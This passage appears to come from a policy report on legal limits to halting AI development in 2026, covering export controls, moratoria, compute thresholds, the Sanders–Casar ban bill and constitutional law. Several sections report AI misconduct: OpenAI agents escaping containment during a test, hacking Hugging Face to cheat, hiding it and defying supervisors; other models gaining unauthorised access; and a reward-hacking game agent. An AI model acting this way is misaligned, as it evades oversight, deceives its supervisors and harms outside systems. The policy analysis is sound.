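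On 26 June the department let a group of trusted partners use Mythos 5 and restored access for Anthropic's foreign staff. Four days later it lifted the controls on both models (Gold 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic that froze its most advanced models*). Meanwhile, the White House had asked OpenAI to limit the release of its next model to government-approved partners. OpenAI complied but said this should not become the long-term default. For a few weeks, the United States had something close to government approval before release, although Congress had never voted for it.

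The legal basis was doubtful. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, by the law firm Mayer Brown, says the department had never before treated an AI model itself as controlled technology. The department had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting a foreigner use software over the internet is not an export. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, calls export controls a blunt tool for this purpose because they regulate transfers across borders, but people everywhere can use a model that stays on American servers.

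The order worked quickly. Two models became unavailable within hours, and Anthropic had to satisfy officials before restoring them. But outsiders could not judge whether the danger justified the order, because the government published neither the letter nor its evidence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) argues that without broader safety rules, the department may have no option but private, one-off orders like this one. Anthropic wants the government to have the power to block unsafe releases, but under a statute with a fair and open process. The order restrained development only slightly, because it kept foreign employees away from two finished models for two weeks while Anthropic could still train new ones.

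### Liability, insurance and public money

Liability law lets a developer go ahead with a technology but makes it pay for the harm it causes. The injured person normally has to prove that the product caused the injury, and often that the maker was careless, whereas licensing puts the burden of proof on the developer. Liability restrains a technology before it causes harm only if developers fear having to pay damages or cannot get insurance.

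Liability restrained nuclear power and the whooping cough vaccine in the United States only until Congress decided that it wanted them. Limits on insurance nearly stopped private nuclear power in the 1950s. Insurers would cover a reactor for at most $60 million, while a bad accident could cost billions, and companies told Congress that they would not build on those terms. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 capped the companies' liability and promised $500 million of public money on top of the private insurance. Lawsuits over the whooping cough vaccine had left only one company supplying the American market by the end of 1984, and doctors faced a shortage. Congress created a compensation fund two years later. Larger studies did not support the claims of brain damage behind many of the suits, so liability had restrained a useful product on weak evidence.

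Liability for AI still depends mostly on general rules about negligence and defective products. The European Commission withdrew a proposed directive on AI liability in 2025. American insurers can now use standard wording that excludes claims about generative AI from general business policies. Such exclusions could discourage smaller companies from using AI, but they are unlikely to stop a leading developer, which can pay ordinary claims itself and does not need insurance to start a training run.

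Recipients of public money must show that they meet the conditions attached to it. Such conditions have little influence over privately funded embryo research or the leading AI companies, which also raise their money privately. Tax relief gives governments more leverage. New York's governor wants to repeal sales tax exemptions for large data centres, and a Senate bill would make their tax benefits depend on meeting standards for efficiency and sustainability. Either measure would raise the price of computing without limiting what anyone does with it.

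### Moratoria on data centres

Data centres need land, electricity and permits, which state and local governments control. On 14 July 2026, New York became the first state to stop new construction of large data centres. Reuters' *New York becomes the first state to impose a data center moratorium* (2026) reports that the order applies to those using 50 megawatts or more, and that officials will issue discretionary permits for them only if the application was already complete. The halt is supposed to last a year, but the governor's office also said it would end once the state finished new environmental standards. The two conditions will conflict if the standards take longer than a year.

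Maine's legislature had passed a similar bill in April, but the governor vetoed it. *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics* (Data Center Watch, 2026) counted fourteen state legislatures with bills to restrict data centres by July, although most restrictions already in force were local. In November, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures and favoured new limits or requirements in 40 of them, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot*. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) lists five Ohio communities that voted to ban data centres altogether and four that voted to ban those using more than 25 megawatts.

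Most of this opposition is about power, water and land. New York's governor cited utility bills and natural resources. The sponsor of Maine's bill said in AP's *Data Center Boom Meets Resistance in Maine* (2026) that data centres had not been shown to benefit electricity customers, water use or the local economy. Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* found that 71 percent of Americans opposed having a data centre nearby, compared with 53 percent for a nuclear plant. When asked for their reasons in their own words, half of the opponents mentioned resource use, about a fifth mentioned local quality of life, and a similar share mentioned economic costs such as higher bills. Worries about AI explained most of the remaining opposition.

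Open-ended questions like Gallup's record the reasons people think of first, so they may understate other motives. The University of Virginia's *Data Center Opinion Project* instead gave people a list of factors that included AI development, and found that a large majority had considered at least five of them. Fear of AI may therefore contribute to the opposition without being the main reason for it.

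The reasons for a moratorium affect when it ends. A developer that builds its own power station and recycles its water can answer most of the objections in New York, even if its models are no safer. Someone who wants to slow AI can vote for the same moratorium as a neighbour worried about electricity bills, but the neighbour may be satisfied much sooner.

So far these measures mainly affect where companies build. Digital Realty, a data centre operator, told Reuters that New York's halt would push investment elsewhere. Existing sites also become more valuable when nobody can build competing ones. If enough places refused new data centres, computing would become scarcer and AI development would probably slow, but companies can still build in willing states and abroad.

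### The White House Accord

The Trump administration chose voluntary commitments for AI developers. On 29 September 2026 the president and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the administration's new name for AI. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes four layers of oversight. Each company is to monitor its models for dangerous abilities and unauthorised access to other systems, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor to check it again, and report to an independent committee of its board.

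The Accord is soft law. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* notes that it creates no new regulatory requirements, though Trump called it morally binding. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the companies agreed on 3 December to form the internal teams and hire the auditors by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. They will also "aim" to have the board committees meet by then.

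These deadlines make it easy to check whether a company has hired an auditor, but not whether the audit is any good. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord names no common auditor and no single testing method. The auditor assesses whether a company's controls work as intended, not whether the model is safe enough to release. The Accord also doesn't bar a company from releasing a model after a bad audit, whereas an applicant for a drug licence cannot sell the drug without proving it is safe.

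### Which AI measures reach development

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | What it restrains |
|---|---|---|
| Chip export controls | In force | Location, by slowing development in China |
| Export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Lifted after 18 days | Release, and briefly the work of foreign staff |
| Illinois audits | Begin in 2028 | Neither development nor release directly |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Proposed | Continued operation of systems already on sale |
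| Sanders–Casar bill | Proposed | Development and release |
| Data-centre moratoria | In force in New York and many localities | Location |
| White House Accord | Voluntary | Neither, unless a company decides to stop |

None of the measures in force stops an American company from training a more capable model and using it internally. Drug law had a similar gap until Congress extended it from sales to tests on people. The gap in AI law has already mattered. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI software. The break-in began during an internal test and involved an unreleased OpenAI model. Two days later, members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. The bill applies to systems that companies offer to others and to incidents outside structured testing, so as written it might not cover the kind of breach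 that prompted it.

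## Defining what a ban on advanced AI would cover

A gap in the wording, like the possible one in the AI Kill Switch Act, would matter more in a ban. Too narrow a definition would let developers lawfully build what legislators feared, while too wide a definition would stop useful products and give companies and voters a reason to demand repeal. A ban on superintelligence must also define something that does not yet exist without covering products that companies already sell.

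### Four ways to define the target

A drafter can define the forbidden technology by the outcome it might cause, what it can do, what goes into making it, or how people use it.

| Definition by | Example | When people can tell that it applies | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | AI that could cause human extinction | With certainty, only after the harm | Experts disagree about the risk beforehand |
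| Capability | AI that exceeds human performance in most fields | After training, through tests | Tests can miss abilities |
| Input | Training that takes more than 10²⁵ operations | Before training starts | The link between the input and the danger changes |
| Use | AI that scores people's social behaviour | When somebody sells or uses the system | Development stays legal |

Weapons treaties define what they ban in different ways. The 1868 ban on exploding bullets used a weight threshold, the protocol on blinding laser weapons depends on what a weapon was designed to do, and the Chemical Weapons Convention depends on what the holder of a chemical intends to do with it. Intent would be a poor test for advanced AI, because a company that built a dangerous system would almost certainly have meant to build a useful one.

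Timing matters most for a ban on development, because developers need to know before training a model whether doing so is legal. They know roughly how many operations a run will take, but they often discover a model's particular abilities only by testing it afterwards. Physical inputs such as data centres are easier still to check. In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to halt construction of new data centres until Congress passes a law that protects the public from the dangers of AI (U.S. Senate, 2026). A halt on construction needs no definition of a dangerous model, though somebody would have to decide whether a later law protected the public well enough to end the halt.

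### The case against defining a ban by its outcome

Some campaigners want to ban artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. Their proposals often describe the target as whatever could lead to human extinction. In *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)* (2025), a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, a lawyer argues that this cannot work as law. Nobody would be left to enforce a ban that applied only once a system had caused extinction, so the law has to forbid an earlier step.

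The lawyer gives examples of laws that already do this. European authorities can fine a company for weak data security even if nobody has deliberately broken in, and American export law penalises supplying restricted software without a licence, whatever the supplier intended. A third example, European product liability, fits less well because it applies only after a defective product has done damage, though manufacturers are then liable even if they took every possible care.

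The argument goes too far in one respect, because "could lead to extinction" describes a risk, and governments often restrict things because of a risk. A nuclear regulator, for example, can refuse a licence before any accident has happened. But experts have no agreed way to tell which AI systems carry the risk of extinction. If the government had to prove that a system carried it, the ban would hardly ever apply, and if developers had to prove that their systems did not, they might never get permission for anything.

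The lawyer was partly answering TsviBT's *What could a policy banning AGI look like?* (2024), which asked whether a vague definition is a problem when the law uses vague terms all the time. The lawyer replied that society can absorb ordinary legal mistakes, such as a court confusing murder with manslaughter, but could not absorb a mistake in applying an AGI ban. People also avoid conduct that might fall under a vague law when the penalty is prison, but the lawyer expected an AGI ban to begin as product safety law, enforced with fines that companies could treat as a business cost. The lawyer roughly guessed that multinational companies use legal tax avoidance to get 80 percent of what illegal evasion would get them. An AGI ban that companies could avoid to that extent would fail.

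The post recommends banning specific AI abilities that could lead to catastrophe. Its illustrative examples are an AI copying itself without human help, acquiring resources on a large scale and systematically deceiving people. It models this approach on nuclear agreements, citing figures such as 8 kilograms of plutonium, 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, and missiles that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres.

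Nuclear law combines a broad prohibition with exact numbers for monitoring. The Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids most of its members from acquiring nuclear weapons but never defines a nuclear weapon. The plutonium and uranium figures are benchmarks that international inspectors use to plan their checks, and the missile figures come from a non-binding arrangement on exports. The Chemical Weapons Convention similarly combines a definition by purpose with lists of chemicals. A ban on AGI might likewise use numbers to decide which projects to inspect, without automatically exempting projects that fall below them.

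One critic in the discussion *Most “AGI ban” proposals define AGI by outcome* replied that a campaign slogan need not contain a legal definition. Americans campaigned for an "assault weapons ban", and the law that followed in 1994 supplied details such as a limit of ten rounds for new magazines. The lawyer did not object to campaigns about extinction, but wanted advocates to take the legal side equally seriously. The gun law shows why, because it identified many of the banned rifles by features such as bayonet mounts and flash suppressors, and manufacturers soon sold very similar rifles without them.

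Other readers thought enforcement mattered more than wording. Governments have used sanctions and military strikes to keep fissile material from some states, and clever legal arguments could not have prevented that. But governments that threaten force still need to agree on what would justify it. Some readers wanted to set the threshold for a ban low, because setting it too high could be fatal. That is reasonable if the danger is as great as they believe, but a lower threshold would forbid more harmless work.

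### How legal proxies fail

Legislators who want to forbid an earlier step usually need a proxy, something easy to observe that stands in for the danger. Governance misspecification occurs when a rule fails because its proxy stops tracking the harm legislators wanted to prevent. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, borrows the idea from AI research. OpenAI researchers once trained an AI to play a boat-racing game and rewarded it for points, assuming it would try to finish the race. Instead, the AI drove in circles collecting the same bonuses, while crashing into other boats and sometimes catching fire.

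An imperfect proxy can still be useful. A speed limit of 55 miles an hour allows some dangerous driving and prohibits some safe driving, but police can enforce it much more consistently than an instruction to drive safely. The paper focuses on proxies that fail badly, and its clearest example of failure through technological change is American export controls on supercomputers.

The US government restricted supercomputer exports to keep rival countries from using the machines to design missiles and nuclear weapons. In 1991 it defined a supercomputer as any machine capable of more than 195 million theoretical operations a second. Commercial computers soon passed that speed, and foreign companies sold them freely, so the rule cost American firms sales without stopping anyone from buying such a computer. Officials raised the limit to 1,500 million in 1994 and 7,000 million in 1996. After four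 more increases it reached 85,000 million, more than 400 times the original figure.

By the late 1990s, engineers could link many ordinary computers into a cluster that outperformed most supercomputers. Raising the limit could not solve this problem, because anyone could still exceed it by buying enough machines that fell below it. The government nevertheless kept the measure until 2006. According to the paper, the limit bore no significant relation to its purpose for nearly seven years.

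Other proxies are wrong from the start. Nevada passed the first American law on driverless cars in 2011, but its definition technically covered new cars with automatic collision avoidance, and the legislature had to replace it. Congress made the opposite mistake in 1992, when it required royalties on digital music recorders but excluded recordings stored on computer hard drives. Within six years a court held that an early MP3 player fell outside the law.

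### A compute threshold worked through

Governments have already used compute thresholds for AI. President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

Suppose legislators want no model to be more capable than the best that 10²⁴ operations can produce today, so they ban training with more than that. If training efficiency triples each year (an illustrative rate), developers will need a third as many operations as the year before to reach the same capability, and after *n* years they will need only 10²⁴ ÷ 3ⁿ.

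| Years after the law passes | Operations needed for the original capability | Operations that a model at the limit would have needed at the start |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁴ | 10²⁴ |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²³ | 3 × 10²⁴ |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²³ | 9 × 10²⁴ |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²² | 2.7 × 10²⁵ |

After three years, a developer can reach the capability the limit first allowed with less than 4 percent of the permitted operations. A developer who uses the full allowance gets a model that would have required 27 times the permitted operations when the law passed. To hold capability steady, the government would have to cut the limit by two thirds every year.

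The real rate of efficiency gains is uncertain. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, estimated that the operations needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, which means efficiency rose about 2.8 times a year, close to the tripling in the example. But their range ran from five months to fourteen. Over three years, the operations needed would fall from 10²⁴ to about 1.7 × 10²³ if halving took fourteen months, and to about 7 × 10²¹ if it took five. A legislator setting yearly cuts in the law would therefore have to choose between third-year figures that differ by a factor of about 25. The rate may also have changed since 2023.

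Computing also gets cheaper. The Institute for Law & AI's paper estimates that the amount of computing the same money buys has historically roughly doubled every two years. Combined with the tripling in the example, this would cut the cost of the original capability about 76-fold in three years, so a training run that cost $10 million would cost about $130,000. Many more people could then afford to train the model that worried legislators, and most would not need a monitored data centre to do it.

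Developers can also add abilities to a finished model that a count of its training operations would not reflect. In January 2025 a team at the University of California, Berkeley, taught an existing open model to reason through problems step by step, using worked answers from another model. The computing cost less than $450, and on some tests the new model matched a reasoning model that OpenAI had released four months earlier. A compute threshold has to specify whether it includes the operations used to train the original model and those used to train the model that supplied the answers. Leaving them out would repeat the mistake of measuring single computers when engineers could link them together.

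A compute threshold can still delay dangerous capabilities, because the largest training runs have usually produced new abilities first, with methods that need less compute following later. Regulators can also apply it before training begins. It works better as a temporary limit than as a permanent definition of which systems are dangerous.

### Remedies and their cost in certainty

Legislators can allow officials to change the limit, and officials can act quickly. Nvidia redesigned its chips to comply with the American export limits of 2022 and kept selling them in China. In October 2023 the Commerce Department announced rules covering the new designs, waived the usual thirty-day wait and put the rules into force in less than a week. But if the limit can change this quickly, a company planning a training run of several months cannot be sure that the run will still be legal at the end.

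Raising a limit is also politically easier than lowering one. Every change to the supercomputer limit was an increase, which let companies sell more. An AI limit that held capability steady would have to fall, outlawing work that was legal the year before, and the companies affected would oppose every cut.

A law that uses several proxies depends less on any one of them. Under the European Union's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a "systemic risk", which brings extra duties, though the developer can argue that its model does not. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing a systemic risk, on grounds such as its abilities or number of users.

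How legislators combine the proxy tests matters as much as which ones they choose. Applying the law to models that meet any one test covers more harmless models, but requiring them to meet every test lets a model escape by failing just one. The AI Kill Switch Act takes the second approach, with tests of training cost and revenue.

A law can also omit proxies and let a regulator or court decide what it covers. The Sherman Act of 1890, the basis of American competition law, simply declares agreements in restraint of trade illegal. It is still in force, but courts have spent more than a century working out which agreements it forbids. A milder version keeps the proxy and adds a clause explaining its purpose, which judges can use in doubtful cases. The Institute for Law & AI's paper recommends this but acknowledges that there is little evidence on whether such clauses work.

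Discretion reduces certainty the most. In June 2026, for example, Anthropic's customers lost access to two models overnight. Discretion suits licensing better than criminal law because a company can ask a regulator for a decision before it acts. A compute threshold could determine who has to apply for a licence, and the regulator could then use tests of the model and its own judgement to decide who gets one.

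### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

The bill that Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026 defines its permanent ban by capability and its temporary pause by compute. It would outlaw developing or deploying artificial superintelligence, which it defines in two parts.

The sponsors changed the first part within three weeks. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary issued when Sanders and Casar announced the bill on 3 September, covered systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", and systems that could easily be modified to do so. The announcement of 23 September, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, describes a system that "exceeds" human performance "across most domains". The change matters because the earlier wording would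 have banned AI that only matched people, which would be AGI.

The newer wording does not specify whether a system has to exceed an average adult, a competent professional or the best expert, or how to count domains. Mathematics might count as one domain or fifty, and that choice could determine whether a system exceeds people in "most" domains.

The second part covers AI capable of destroying or disempowering humanity, including by overthrowing the federal government. This is close to the outcome definition that the LessWrong lawyer criticised. It would apply before a catastrophe, because having the capability is enough. But a prosecutor would have to rely on indirect evidence, because it would be unsafe to test a system by letting it try to overthrow a government.

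The bill also bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which is much closer to what the lawyer recommended. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists three: giving "uplift" to the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying its own functions. HK01's *美國民主黨擬推法案永久禁超級AI 違規比照核武級可囚20年*, a Hong Kong news report, adds avoiding shutdown commands and carrying out unauthorised cyberattacks. Testers can look for these characteristics, but drafters would still need to set a threshold for each, since even a search engine gives a weapons designer some help.

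The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that the pause would generally cover systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations. The head of a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would adjust this threshold every year. During the pause, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune such a system, and developers could not deploy any they had not yet released. Without an exception, the ban on modification would stop a company from fixing a dangerous fault in a model already on sale.

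The EU uses the same number to decide who has extra duties, but the American bill uses it to decide who has to stop, so a poorly chosen figure would do more damage in the bill. The research group Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. The pause would therefore cover even models the size of GPT-4, which was already old when Sanders introduced the bill.

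Under the definitions used here, the pause is a moratorium and the rule against superintelligence is a ban. The pause ends when the department is fully staffed and has issued the required safety rules. A president or Congress that disliked AI could prolong the pause by leaving posts empty, much as the expiry of an ethics board in 1980 blocked federal funding for embryo research. An administration that favoured the industry could end the pause early by hiring quickly and writing weak rules.

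The penalties address the lawyer's worry about fines. Company decision-makers who recklessly break certain provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years, and other employees could be banned from the industry for ten years. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* explains that a "corporate death penalty" would force a company to dissolve. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* adds that the government could seize intellectual property and other assets connected with a violation.

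Such heavy penalties make vague wording more dangerous. Recklessness usually means knowingly taking a serious and unjustified risk. A developer who cannot predict which abilities a training run will produce might be taking that risk just by starting it. The bill partly deals with this by requiring companies to submit plans to the department before development, though companies cannot include abilities that nobody expects.

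Neither version of the bill has left committee. S. 5493 is before the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation, and H.R. 10538 is before the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform. If the current Congress doesn't pass them before it ends in January 2027, both will lapse and the sponsors would have to reintroduce them. Representative Yassamin Ansari, one of the original sponsors, wants Democrats to make the pause and the ban a priority on the first day of the new Congress.

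Fortune's *Bernie Sanders bill would ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports that several current employees of AI companies support the bill. President Trump, who could veto it, describes superintelligence as a race that the United States must win. The Alliance for Secure AI wants Congress to act on the risks but called for a more measured approach.

### Whether existing models already meet the words

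Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) argues that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban. The announcement of 23 September supports this by warning that AI models can get around restrictions to hack into computers, create viruses never seen before and automate research to build smarter AI. All three capabilities resemble precursor characteristics.

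Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked Hugging Face to find answers to their assignment. The agents tried to hide their cheating and acknowledged to one another that they were breaking their supervisors' instructions. On an ordinary reading, this was both deception and an unauthorised cyberattack. MeriTalk reports that models from Anthropic and Meta have also gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems.

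Tom's Guide says the bill would not automatically prohibit every existing chatbot, which is probably right for weaker systems if officials read the list sensibly. But taken literally, "deceive humans" could cover almost any language model, because even a small one can write a convincing lie when asked. The provision needs a threshold, such as covering only systems that deceive their developers without being told to.

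It is harder to say whether any model meets the main definition of superintelligence. A prosecutor could make a serious case that the best models already outperform the average adult in most written work, but the case would be much weaker if the comparison were with the best human expert in each field.

The sponsors may want the precursor ban to cover some current models. Casar said the bill would "immediately halt" certain dangerous capabilities, but told reporters that it would not pause all AI systems. The new department would supervise the removal of these capabilities, so a company might be able to keep a model after changing it. Removing them could be difficult because the knowledge that helps someone design a biological weapon overlaps with what a vaccine researcher needs, and users can sometimes recover abilities that developers thought they had removed.

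### The British bill and the EU's prohibited practices

*The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reported in September that Britain also has a bill that seeks to ban superintelligent AI. British drafters therefore face the same problem of deciding which abilities count and whom to compare a system with. The 1990 embryo law is a warning to them, because a court briefly held that its definition of an embryo did not cover cloned embryos.

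The EU has already banned some AI, but it defined the target by use. The list in Article 5 of the AI Act, which began to apply in February 2025, had eight entries:

- harmful manipulation through hidden or deceptive techniques
- harmful exploitation of people's age, disability or poverty
- social scoring that leads to unjustified or disproportionate treatment
- predicting that someone will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality
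- building facial recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting images
- inferring emotions at work or school, except for medical or safety reasons
- using biometric data to sort people by traits such as race or sexual orientation
- live facial recognition by police in public places, with exceptions

None of these prohibitions depends on how capable the system is. The list could cover a crude program that scores citizens, but not a superintelligent system that did none of the things listed.

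The LessWrong post objects that the Act leaves companies free to develop the prohibited systems, relies on fines and applies only after measurable harm. The last point is overstated, because selling a prohibited system can be enough to break the law, and the rule on manipulation also covers harm that is reasonably likely. The fines can reach €35 million or 7 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with sales of €50 billion could owe €3.5 billion.

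The objection about development is sound. Waiting to apply a ban until somebody sells or uses a system makes sense for social scoring, which harms nobody during development, but less sense for AI that can cause damage during testing, as the OpenAI agents did at Hugging Face.

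## Limits that United States law sets on halting AI development

A ban with a workable definition could still fail in court. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google make the most capable public models and are all American companies, so a ban would achieve little unless it bound them under American law. Someone would almost certainly ask a federal judge to suspend the ban. In June 2026, one of Anthropic's customers sued eleven days after the Commerce Department restricted the company's models. An international agreement would not avoid the problem, because the Supreme Court has treated treaties as subject to constitutional rights since 1957.

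*Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (Mark, 2025) examines the legal risks of requiring licences for powerful models and of making some AI research secret by law. It considers free speech, administrative law and the Fourteenth Amendment, which guarantees fair procedure and equal treatment. All three limit what the government can do about AI, but in Mark's view none of them rules out regulation. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns for a halt to superintelligence, supervised the project. MIRI presents the paper as a starting point because the subject is outside its team's expertise.

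### Computer code as speech

The First Amendment forbids laws that abridge the freedom of speech. A law that restricts speech because of its content must pass strict scrutiny, which requires a compelling purpose and a close fit to that purpose. A law that affects speech for reasons unrelated to its content faces intermediate scrutiny, which gives the government more leeway. A law that restricts only economic activity needs just a rational connection to a legitimate purpose, and courts almost always uphold it. How strictly a court would review a halt on AI development therefore depends largely on whether that development counts as speech.

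The closest precedents come from the export controls on encryption. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle, and the government told him he needed a licence. In 1999 a three-judge panel of a federal appeals court ruled for Bernstein because programmers use source code, the version of a program that people write and read, to explain ideas to one another. The panel left open whether the same was true of object code, the version that a computer runs. The court then withdrew the opinion so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case, which means that the opinion, though famous, is not binding. The government loosened its rules before the rehearing took place.

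Later courts agreed that source code is speech but gave more weight to what it does. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects encryption source code, but told the trial judge to consider the program's function when weighing the government's reasons for restricting it. In 2001 a third court upheld an order that stopped a hacker magazine from posting a program for unlocking copy-protected DVDs. The court treated the program as speech, but because the law targeted its ability to unlock discs rather than any idea it expressed, the court applied intermediate scrutiny, and the law survived.

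### The hydrogen bomb article

A prior restraint is a government bar on expression before publication. Courts presume such bars unconstitutional, even when national security is at stake. In 1971 the Supreme Court let newspapers print the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Justice Potter Stewart wrote that he could not say publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country, and lawyers have since treated that phrase as the test.

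One judge has found that the government met the standard for blocking a publication in advance. In 1979 *The Progressive*, a political magazine, planned to publish an article by the journalist Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had worked from public sources and interviews, without access to classified documents. The government relied on the Atomic Energy Act, which treats such information as secret even if someone works it out independently. The judge blocked the article, reasoning that wrongly allowing it might contribute to a nuclear war, after which nobody would have any rights to protect. Six months later a Wisconsin newspaper printed a letter containing much of the same information. The government dropped the case before an appeals court could rule.

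The *Progressive* case is a weak precedent for AI because a single trial judge decided it and the secret came out anyway. The government also knew exactly what a hydrogen bomb could do, whereas Mark doubts that speculative risks, even of extinction, would justify a prior restraint. Since Mark wrote, OpenAI's agents have done documented harm by breaking into Hugging Face, but that harm was far from the kind of damage Stewart described.

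### Papers, algorithms, weights, outputs and training

AI development includes several activities that courts would probably treat differently. Publishing research has the strongest protection. A law forbidding scientists to publish a new training method would be a clear prior restraint, and the government would have to show that the particular paper was dangerous enough to justify the ban.

Engineers write training algorithms as programs that other engineers can read, and discuss them much as Bernstein's colleagues might have discussed Snuffle. Mark thinks the First Amendment probably protects these programs, though a court might be less sympathetic to a company that keeps its code secret than to an academic who wants to share it. Even so, a law can restrict the scale on which people run a program while leaving them free to publish it.

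Model weights are harder to describe as communication. Nobody reads them to learn what an author thinks, and no author chose the billions of numbers individually. Mark compares them to object code. The comparison is imperfect because researchers study published weights and learn from them, so a ban on releasing them would restrict some exchange of knowledge. But the government would restrict weights because of what a model can do when someone runs it, and that kind of reason succeeded in the DVD case.

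Models mostly produce text, which people use in essays, speeches and campaign leaflets. Mark expects courts to protect this text as the speech of the person using the model, without treating the model itself as a speaker. Readers have rights too, and in 1965 the Supreme Court protected Americans' right to receive foreign propaganda by post, even though its authors had no rights under the Constitution. A rule against instructions for making biological weapons would restrict text because of its content and so face strict scrutiny. It might well survive, because in 2010 the Court upheld a ban on giving even peaceful legal training to terrorist groups. Breaking into a computer is not speech in any useful sense, even when an agent does it by producing text.

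The act of training matters most for a halt, and no court has decided whether the First Amendment covers it. Rinehart (2024), in *Would It Even Be Constitutional to Pause AI?*, complains that advocates of a six-month pause in 2023 hardly considered what law could support one. Rinehart quotes John Villasenor of the Brookings Institution, who sees a "good (though untested) argument" for a constitutional right to train a large model on lawfully obtained data. Supreme Court decisions give the argument some support. In a 2011 case about the sale of pharmacy records, the Court said that creating information is speech. In 1983 it struck down a special tax on the paper and ink that newspapers used. A judge who thinks of a data centre as a kind of printing press might see a limit on computing as similar to that tax.

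Rinehart relies heavily on *Bernstein* without mentioning that the court withdrew the opinion. More importantly, showing that training deserves some protection would not settle the case. A compute threshold applies regardless of a model's output, and people could keep using existing models, so intermediate scrutiny seems more likely than strict scrutiny. In January 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously upheld a law banning TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it. The Court assumed that the law affected speech, but gave substantial weight to Congress's judgement about national security. Villasenor and Rinehart have identified a real obstacle to a pause, but Congress could probably overcome it with good evidence and a neutral rule, though a president acting alone would find that harder.

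Mark worries more about an outright moratorium than about licensing, because a moratorium offers no route to approval. Licensing carries legal risk too, because courts normally require clear standards, quick decisions and access to a judge when officials approve speech in advance. Courts also put the burden of proof on the government in these cases, whereas a drug-style system puts it on the developer. If a court treated AI licensing like film censorship, for which courts developed these rules in 1965, it might strike down the developer's burden of proof. Courts do not require all of these safeguards when a permit system ignores content, so a regulator would face less legal risk testing whether a model can act without permission than judging what it says.

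### What agencies can do without a new law

A federal agency has only the powers that Congress gives it, and judges now interpret those powers more strictly. Under the major questions doctrine, an agency needs clear permission from Congress before it decides a matter of vast economic or political importance. The Supreme Court named the doctrine in 2022, when it held that the Environmental Protection Agency could not use its general power to set pollution standards to push the country's power stations from coal towards cleaner energy.

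In *Loper Bright* (2024), the Court also overturned a forty-year-old rule that judges should accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. Judges must now decide for themselves what a law means. An agency that read a vague safety phrase in an old law as covering AI training could no longer expect a court to defer. Congress can still explicitly give an agency discretion, for example by telling it to adjust a compute threshold every year.

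In February 2026, the Supreme Court ruled six to three against tariffs that President Trump had imposed under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which lets a president "regulate" imports in an emergency. SCOTUSblog's *Supreme Court strikes down tariffs* (2026) reports that Chief Justice Roberts rejected an exception to the major questions doctrine for emergencies or foreign affairs. But only two other justices joined him on the doctrine, while three reached the same result by reading the law in the ordinary way. The law professor Ronald Levin concludes in The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026) that the doctrine may matter less than people had thought.

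That does little to help a president who wants to halt AI under an old law, because all six justices in the majority refused to read a huge power into a general word. The case also shows that an unlawful order can have large effects before a court strikes it down. The government had collected more than $200 billion in tariffs by the time it lost.

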